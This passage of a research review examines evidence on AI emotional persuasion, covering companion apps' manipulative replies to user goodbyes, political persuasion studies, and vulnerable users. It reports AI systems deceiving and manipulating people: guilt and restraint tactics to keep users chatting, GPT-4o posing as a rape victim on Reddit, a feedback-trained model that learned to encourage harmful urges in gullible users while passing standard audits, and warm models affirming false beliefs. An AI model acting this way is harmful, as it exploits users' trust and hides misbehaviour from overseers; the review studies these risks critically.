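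A participant in a 14-minute conversation can raise objections and get answers, which the reader of a leaflet can't do. The outcomes also differ, since the fear average combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, much of it about health, while the AI figures are for opinions on UK policy or gifts from a £1 bonus. The comparison groups differ as well, because some of the fear appeals were compared with milder ones. Even a perfectly matched comparison would be between fear appeals and the information the AI was supplying.

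The human persuaders in the same experiments are a much better benchmark, because they had the same format, outcome and control group. Their effects range from about 0.13 to 0.39, which is close to the averages for written fear and guilt appeals. The AI moved attitudes 1.3 to 2.7 times as far as the human persuaders did, depending on who those persuaders were. The conversational format therefore doesn't explain the AI's advantage by itself.

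### Which emotions have a like-for-like test

For fear, guilt, anger and hope, no published experiment appears to have set a model's appeal against a person's on the same topic.

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) comes closest to testing fear, and it isolated threat more cleanly than the small experiment on "emotional urgency". ChatGPT 3.5 wrote 500-word messages about lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures, in either a sombre or a humorous tone. The researchers randomly assigned 480 American smokers to read one of these messages or an essay on how tobacco grows.

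The sombre messages aroused more fear than the humorous ones (d about 0.33) and made the health risks seem more likely (d about 0.28). They also raised perceived risk compared with the essay. Neither kind of message made smokers reliably more willing to quit.

With about 190 people reading a threat and 95 reading the essay, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.35 or more. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.29, the average for human fear appeals, so it doesn't show that model-written threats fail where human ones work. The published example of a threat message also tells smokers that quitting would protect their sight and bones but offers no help with quitting. If Witte's model of fear appeals is right, smokers who doubt they can quit may need that help.

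ChatGPT wrote all the messages, but the researchers attributed half to human experts and half to AI. Although readers found the experts more credible, the label did not affect perceived risk or intentions. The experiment tests what people think of AI as a source and does not compare its fear appeals with ones written by people.

The table lists the closest evidence for each emotion. "Human equivalent" means an appeal of the same kind made by a person in the same experiment.

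| Emotion | Closest evidence on models | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Sombre messages to smokers | No |
| Amusement | Humorous messages to the same smokers | No |
| Guilt | One of many tactics in the experiments on manipulative conversation | No |
| Anticipated regret | Conversations about signing a petition | No |
| Anger | Moral outrage, combined with empathy, in the petition conversations | No |
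| Hope | No separate test | No |
| Any emotion the writer chose | Charity posts | Yes |

Only the charity posts qualify, and their writers could choose any emotion or none. The model's lead of about 0.1 over writers who were not professional fundraisers is therefore the best available estimate for short emotional appeals in general. The results don't show how much of that lead came from pity, hope or guilt, and polished prose may explain more of it than any of them.

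## Companion apps and other deployed systems

The persuader was a stranger in the experiments described so far, but a companion app offers a character that the user comes back to, often as a friend or romantic partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users of one such app, Replika, felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. A plea from this character draws on an attachment that a charity can't count on when it writes to donors. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School adds that companions seem to need care as well as give it, so users can feel responsible for them.

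The goal is also different. A fundraiser wants a donation, whereas an app that earns money from engagement wants the user to keep talking.

### How the apps reply to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye, which signals that the app is about to lose the user's attention. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users say goodbye before they leave, and on some apps more than half do so after a long conversation.

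The team collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. They describe the farewells as real, but a GPT model played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team created a new Replika profile for each conversation and picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. The audit therefore shows how the apps respond to new users.

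Two people sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.91 or higher for every app). The percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used two tactics. The example of an ignored goodbye comes from msg global.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
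| Emotional neglect: the character will suffer | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Curiosity hook, which the researchers call fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Restraint: the user may not leave | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
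| Ignoring the goodbye | "So… what's your favorite bubble tea flavor?" | 3.2% |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellness, used none in 200 replies. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without using these tactics.

The first version of the paper gave an overall rate of 43%. Later versions give 37.4%, the average for the five apps that used the tactics. Including Flourish, which did not use them, would lower the average to 31%. Leaving out both Flourish and Chai gives 43.4%, which may explain the original 43%, though this is a guess.

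The definition of manipulation affects the rate more than this discrepancy does. The largest category is replies like "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say to a guest. Without them, the rate for the five apps would be between 25% and 27%. The audit also can't show whether companies trained or instructed their models to keep users from leaving, or whether the models learned such replies from fiction and role-play.

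### What people did after the goodbye

De Freitas's team then ran three preregistered experiments with 3,458 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The researchers told them the required time was over and had them send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

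| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | d, messages | d, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | – | – |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. Harvard Gazette says that all six tactics worked, but the experiment didn't test one of them, ignoring the goodbye. The widely quoted 14-fold increase in engagement compares the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook with the number sent after the neutral goodbye. The ratio is large because people who got the neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The hook added about three messages and 82 seconds.

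The choice of control probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. The neutral reply wished people "a calm and peaceful day", which ends the conversation, whereas most of the manipulative replies invite an answer. An ordinary question, such as "Was there anything else you wanted to talk about?", might also have kept people for a minute. Without a control like that, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the emotional tactics and how much came from inviting an answer.

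People can also stay longer without being persuaded. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, so many of the extra messages were second goodbyes. Someone who stays on the phone another minute to say a polite goodbye to the ambulance service's fundraiser has not agreed to give $20. These effect sizes are therefore not comparable with the average of 0.19 for guilt appeals.

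### Why curiosity worked better than guilt

The plea "I exist solely for you" had the smallest effect of the five. The researchers asked people how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie replied, to test whether those feelings explained the extra engagement.

Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. It had the opposite effect after the needy plea, which may have made people less interested in what Jessie would say next. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending short retorts. For example, one person answered the plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

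In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are poor at noticing that a curiosity hook is manipulating them, but that they resist guilt and coercion because those are more obvious. A later summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) supports this, reporting that curiosity was less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they perceived manipulative intent. But people did notice the hook to some extent, since in the third experiment they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

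A simpler explanation is that users gain something by answering the hook. Jessie has one more thing to say, and they can find out what it is by sending a single message. Answering the plea would only relieve guilt, and a person who met Jessie 15 minutes ago has little reason to feel guilty.

The evidence on feelings is weaker than the evidence on behaviour. People rated their feelings after the extra conversation, so those who stayed may have inferred from staying that they had been curious. The researchers also randomized Jessie's reply but not the feelings it produced, so those feelings may not be what made people stay.

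The second experiment tested whether the hook needs a longer acquaintance to work. It randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for five or 15 minutes and then get either the hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook worked equally well after both chat lengths, so it evidently doesn't depend on attachment. However, these experiments provide little evidence about guilt, because nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes and the researchers expected guilt to matter mainly in closer relationships.

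### What the tactics cost the app

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it and how likely they would be to criticise it to others.

| Reply to the goodbye | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Curiosity hook | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 |
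| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 |

Expressing neediness and trying to restrain the user both work when the user tries to leave, but they harm the sender, so they backfire only in the weakest sense. They also made people more inclined to hold the company legally liable. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and possessive.

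The curiosity hook kept people longest and did not measurably worsen scores on either scale. A company that cared only about engagement would therefore use it instead of guilt, and a regulator who looked only for distressing messages would miss it.

The harm to the company is less certain than the extra minutes, because people were stating intentions about an app they had never used. The neutral reply was also rather cold ("Okay. That's all for now"), which could have made the milder tactics look less harmful than they are. No published study seems to have followed users for long enough to show whether those who get these replies cancel their subscriptions, which a company would need to know.

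### Users who already know the character

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, unlike the participants in the experiments, had been attached to an AI companion. All had been in a romantic relationship with one between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 also shared parts of their chat logs.

Guilt seems to have had more influence on these users. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another had to swear each morning that she loved her companion, which claimed not to believe her. A man told ChatGPT, which was playing his partner, that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

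The harshest appeal in the study, a suicide threat from a Character.AI character when a user tried to leave, may have backfired. The relationship ended, and the user told the researchers that she was now afraid to try another one. The study had sixteen volunteers, some recruited because they had posted about their companions, so it can't show how common these tactics or reactions are. Their accounts are still evidence that the tactics occur outside an audit, and that a plea which fails on a stranger can work on someone who is attached.

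*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romance may hold people's attention, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic.

No independent team appears to have repeated the farewell audit or the experiments. The closest work is *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), which followed a script through five popular companion apps, from sign-up to cancelling a subscription. All five had substantial design features that served engagement or payment at the user's expense. For example, HiWaifu answers every closed chat with a pop-up suggesting similar characters. These findings support the general picture but don't test the 37.4% figure,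 because the study looked at interfaces more than conversation and only Replika was in both samples.

Some rules have changed since the audit. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that Character.AI is capping use by under-18s at two hours a day, banning open-ended chats for them and phasing out their access. These limits don't affect how its characters answer an adult's goodbye. American lawmakers have introduced hundreds of bills on chatbot safety, but according to Karpas, most would require apps to tell or remind users that they are talking to a machine. People in the experiments stayed even though they knew that Jessie was an AI.

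### Missing evidence of persuasion in politics

If models persuade as well as the experiments suggest, their influence should be visible outside them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that in politics and on social media it isn't. The main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that these weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly.
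- One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.
- Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, although a late swing caused by AI advertising should have favoured Republicans.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

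The advertisements are weak evidence against the experiments. An advertisement made with AI is still a single message, and models have only a small advantage over people in that format. The election result also can't show what the advertisements did, because nobody knows how Republicans would have fared without them. Any effect that came early enough would already have been in the polls. OpenAI could report only the influence operations it caught.

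The chatbot figures are more informative, but they suggest that a model could be very persuasive in conversation and still have no detectable effect on an election result, because it reaches so few people. If a campaign texted 100,000 voters and got the same response, about 1,700 would reply, and between 170 and 340 of them would stay for an hour. Even if the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of those who replied, the campaign would gain about 170 votes, far too few for a poll to detect.

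*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a case that goes against Tadepalli's claim. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, with replies written by GPT-4o. The accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. Some replies gave false personal testimony, with the account posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The people they persuaded were not paid and didn't know they were in a study.

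This shows that a model can persuade outside the laboratory, possibly with emotional lies, but the forum's users had asked to be argued with. Linch's overall judgement is still close to Tadepalli's. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional. Linch also doubts that the small donations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues predict larger gifts.

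### Reach and willingness to talk

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) attributes the gap to the difficulty of getting people's attention, which it says is much harder than persuading them. The cost estimates that Simon cites support this. Including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional methods. Generating the model's text costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably the cost of reaching people.

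Few people seem to want to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. That figure is second-hand, but it is in line with the 1.7% who answered the campaign's texts.

Conversations with a chatbot may fail even when users have agreed to them. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers invited Reddit users whose toxic comments had been removed to discuss them with a chatbot. Many of the first conversations failed. The users were defensive and found the bots condescending, and the researchers had to rewrite both the invitation and the chatbot's instructions.

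People may, however, resist less once they are talking about something that matters less to them. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them talked with a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. This only partly answers Simon, because everyone in the experiments had already agreed to take part.

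Companion apps are a stronger answer to Tadepalli's argument. Chai and Replika have millions of active users, who open the apps by choice and may talk to the same character for months. Their companies don't have to buy these users' attention, and a political campaign's low reply rate is not evidence of how much the apps influence them. That argument is limited to politics and social media, so it doesn't cover companion apps.

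Little is known so far about what the companies could do with that attention. The farewell experiments found that users sent a few more messages and stayed about a minute longer, but didn't measure whether they changed their opinions or bought anything. To measure persuasion, an app's operator would have to randomly vary whether a familiar character makes an emotional appeal for something outside the conversation, such as a donation or a paid upgrade, and record what users do. Operators could run that test on their own users at little cost, but outside researchers would need their cooperation.

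## Evidence on vulnerable audiences

Many people worry that emotional appeals from AI will work best on those least able to cope with them, such as lonely teenagers or people in a mental health crisis, but hardly any experiments have tested this. Researchers know more about how models treat users who seem vulnerable than about how those users respond.

### Traits, states and relationships

People can be vulnerable because of a lasting trait, such as a chronic illness, or a passing state, such as grief. A widow might be easy to frighten about money in the month after the funeral, but no easier to frighten than her neighbours two years later. Vulnerability can also depend on who sends the message. A patient who needs the ambulance for weekly dialysis may find it hard to refuse a letter from the ambulance service that appeals to guilt, but would throw away the same letter from the local theatre.

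Experimenters can record a participant's age once, but they need to measure distress on the day of the message. They can study dependence only with a sender that participants depend on, not a chatbot they started using 15 minutes earlier.

Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companion apps can make lonely people dependent on them. Lonely people use the apps to feel better, but the companies earn more when users stay dependent, so the companies may profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. Muldoon and Parke base this argument on incentives and don't measure how often it happens.

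### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has "the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting" someone's behaviour, so a company can break the rule without meaning to. The distortion must also cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to.

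The AI Act's rule covers lasting traits better than temporary states. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, read the Act's list of causes of vulnerability as exhaustive. Disability means a long-term impairment, which seems to exclude recent grief. The Act gives only two examples of a social or economic situation, extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, so Galli and Novelli consider it unclear whether a temporary problem such as losing a job would count.

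Dependence on a chatbot is not on the list either. Galli and Novelli propose treating interaction with an AI system as a "specific social situation", which could bring such dependence under the rule. The idea has some support elsewhere in the Act. Two of its recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, link vulnerability to dependence in the case of people who rely on public benefits and migrants awaiting an official decision (Oxford University Press, 2024).

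A companion app could also break Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation of anyone. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Authorities would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider the effect on a specific person if the manipulation is highly personalised.

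Neither rule bans emotional appeals in general. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an AI system is probably engaging in lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant laws. A letter that uses guilt to ask pensioners for $20 would probably not cause significant harm, even if a model wrote it and the appeal was entirely unfair.

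### Easily harmed or easily persuaded

The EU rule doesn't require proof that a vulnerable group is easier to persuade than other people. That is sensible, because a group can be at greater risk of harm without being easier to persuade.

Suppose a scammer pretends to be the ambulance service and asks for $500. Of 100 well-paid residents, six send the money. Of 100 residents on the lowest pensions, only three do. The pensioners were half as easy to persuade, but they may now be unable to pay for heating, while the well-paid residents are merely annoyed. If the scammer then sends the pensioners four more letters each, because they are at home to answer the phone, their losses could also become more frequent. A rough formula separates these factors:

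expected harm = appeals received × chance that each one succeeds × damage when it does

An audit of how models treat different users is evidence about the first factor. Persuasion experiments measure only the second, and statistics on fraud losses are mainly evidence about the third.

### Who responds to appeals written by people

In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals worked better in samples with a larger share of women. Taken literally, the trend implies that an appeal's effect would be 0.30 larger in an all-female group than in an all-male one, a difference about as large as the average effect. But the analysis compared samples, not individuals, and studies with mostly female samples may cover different topics, such as breast screening. The result therefore doesn't show that women are easier to persuade through fear.

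On average, people who weren't yet doing what the message recommended were about as easy to persuade as people who were already doing it.

Some of the people most at risk may still react defensively. Witte's model predicts this for a heavy smoker who has tried to quit five times, and the one-sided message about HIV testing backfired most among women who saw large obstacles to the test. Being hard to persuade can make such people vulnerable to harm, as when the smoker throws away the clinic's letter and remains likely to die of smoking.

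Teenagers can resist emotional appeals too. In one experiment, 240 US high-school students read messages that urged them to take school seriously and used a low, moderate or high level of guilt. Guilt made the students angry. It also made them think negatively about the message, but only because they noticed it was using guilt to persuade them. Students with these reactions agreed less with the message, and the guiltier students felt, the less positive they were about taking school seriously.

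This suggests that teenagers are not simply easy targets for guilt. No adults took part, so it doesn't show that teenagers resist guilt more than adults do. The link between guilt and attitudes is also partly a correlation, because the researchers could assign the messages but not how guilty each student felt. Students who already disliked school may have had more to feel guilty about. Even the mildest message used some guilt, so the experiment can't show whether saying nothing would have been better.

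### Older people and scam emails

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures cited in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). There were about 147,000 victims, so the average loss was roughly $33,000. These losses are severe, but the figures don't measure whether an older person is more likely than a younger one to believe a given message.

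Heiding and Lermen sent up to three phishing emails written by language models to each of 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The links were harmless and led to a page that explained the experiment. Twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked a link (confidence interval about 6% to 18%).

The study had no younger group, so the 11% doesn't show that older people are easier to deceive. It also had no human-written emails, so it can't show whether the models wrote better scams than a human criminal would. Heiding and Lermen suggest that the true rate may be higher, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. But it could be lower, because people who expect emails from researchers may think clicking is safe. Clicking is also only the first step in a scam, and participants had no chance to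 send money or reveal a password.

The results provide even less evidence about emotional appeals. The one email Heiding and Lermen printed offered free coffee at a charity event, and it did get clicks. They told the model to use understated language and a calm request. That is some evidence that a scam can work without fear or urgency, but the study didn't compare calm emails with frightening ones.

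### Young people, companions and loneliness

Many young people already use AI for emotional purposes. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Most of these young companion users had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents had one, and even if the other 7% all used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the companion users.

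Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warn that this could have several explanations. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may take up time users would have spent with friends, or something else may cause both. For example, a girl who moves to a new town may lose her friends and download a companion app in the same month. She would have been lonely without the app, but her survey answers would seem to suggest that the app made her lonely.

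Statistical adjustment can account only for causes the researchers measured. Asking the same people again a year later would show whether the loneliness or the companion came first, but the girl's move could still explain both.

An experiment avoids this problem by changing how much AI people use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell in the 14-day group compared with the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and was still lower two weeks after people had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The 14-day group also met more people in person. Some said they had asked others for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

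This is evidence that using AI can make people lonelier, but it doesn't show that AI companions do, because productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of the participants. A companion might replace human contact more directly than a writing assistant does, or it might comfort people who have little contact to lose. The participants also knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see friends.

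None of this shows whether lonely people are easier to persuade. A lonely user may give in to an AI companion's plea because its company matters more to them. The interviews with people who had been in romantic relationships with AI make this plausible, but the interviewees were selected for their attachment to AI rather than for being lonely.

### How models learned to single out susceptible users

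A model may treat some users worse even when nobody has told it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen. They had a small model, Llama 3 8B, talk to simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, trained it to produce more of what users liked, and repeated the process several times.

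In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users with an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of the users approved of good advice. A minority, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged the urge. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

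Such behaviour is easy to miss. An auditor who read 30 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 55% chance of seeing none with the susceptible 2% of users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which Williams and colleagues also ran, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. A language model simulated the users' reactions, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward bad advice. The trained model also mostly told users what they wanted to hear, which is different from using fear or guilt to change their minds.

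Later work suggests that models can treat vulnerable users differently without this kind of training. In the PersuSafety benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that two ordinary models used more emotional manipulation when given information about a target's weaknesses. Under the European Commission guidelines, the ban can apply even if the manipulation is unintended, as when a system learns deceptive techniques during training because they improve its performance. No published study seems to have repeated Williams and colleagues' experiment with real users.

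### Warm models and sad users

Some of the strongest recent evidence concerns friendliness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten conversations, then compared each model with its original on questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

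The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average across models and tasks, although the paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user added a sentence expressing sadness. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference, so the presence of an extra sentence about feelings doesn't by itself explain the larger gap.

The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, with the largest effect when users expressed sadness. In one example, a user felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. Emotion in general added little, however. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

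Warmth itself probably caused the gap between the warm models and the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points.

Companion apps could be particularly prone to this problem, since they promise warmth and some of their users are sad. The study measured the models' answers but didn't test whether sad people believed them, so it is evidence that sad users may receive more falsehoods, not that they are easier to convince. The models also agreed with users instead of trying to change their minds. Agreeing could still do serious damage if the user already holds a harmful belief, such as that nobody would miss them.

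### Groups that no experiment has covered

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned emotional appeals written by a language model to minors, recently bereaved people, people with dementia or people with a diagnosed mental illness.

The large general experiments can't fill this gap. The subgroup results for AI against expert persuaders compare how well each persuaded, so they don't show which groups were easier to persuade. The differences Google DeepMind found between countries are weak evidence about vulnerability within a country. In the study by Shen and colleagues, people's demographics and personality didn't reliably help to predict how far their beliefs would move. If that holds more widely, the groups that seem vulnerable may not be the easiest to persuade.

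Evidence is lacking partly because the experiments are hard to run ethically. To learn whether guilt works better on depressed people, an experimenter would have to send some of them a message meant to make them feel guilty, and excessive guilt is already a symptom of depression. Warning them in advance could spoil the test, and an explanation afterwards might not undo the harm. Children can't consent for themselves, and someone in a crisis may not be able to consent freely. Williams and colleagues cite cost and possible ethical problems as reasons for not training their model on real users.

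Sample size is another obstacle. To compare the effect of an appeal on two groups, a researcher has to subtract one uncertain estimate from another. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the total number of participants needed is roughly:

N ≈ 31.4 ÷ (p(1 − p) × D²)

Here p is the vulnerable group's share of the sample and D is the difference between the two effects, in standard deviations. If an appeal has an effect of 0.25 on lonely people and 0.15 on everyone else, detecting the difference would take about 12,500 people when half the sample is lonely and about 35,000 when one in ten is. Detecting an average effect of 0.20 takes only about 800. A study that finds no difference between groups may therefore be too small to detect one.

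### Safer designs

Researchers can learn a lot without trying to harm anyone, for example by testing appeals that would benefit the reader if they worked. An experimenter could measure loneliness among adult volunteers, then randomly assign them to receive a hopeful or a factual message about getting a flu vaccination. This would show whether lonely people respond more to hope, although the result might not apply to appeals to guilt or to appeals from an AI companion they love.

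Simulated scams also seem workable for studying older people, as long as the links are harmless and an explanation follows immediately. Heiding and Lermen's study would be much more informative if it included a younger group, some emails written by people, and calm and frightening versions of the same request.

Researchers can start studying emotional persuasion of people in distress by testing only the models, which puts nobody at risk. They can give a model the same question with and without a sign of grief or illness and compare the replies, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with sadness. This can show which users get more manipulation or more falsehoods, but not what those users would do in response.

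A fourth possibility is to remove a tactic that people already encounter. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people, and an app's operator could similarly switch off guilt-laden replies to goodbyes for a random half of its users. If lonely users' behaviour changed more than other users' did, that would be direct evidence that the replies influenced them more. The experiment would spare some users a tactic that might be harming them, without exposing anyone to a new one.

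Age limits may let researchers make comparisons without running an experiment. Where an app restricts users under 18, they could compare people just below that age with people just above it, who should be similar in most other ways. They would need users' true ages, since some 17-year-olds will say they are 18. The comparison would also measure the effect of losing access to the whole app, not the effect of any one emotional appeal.
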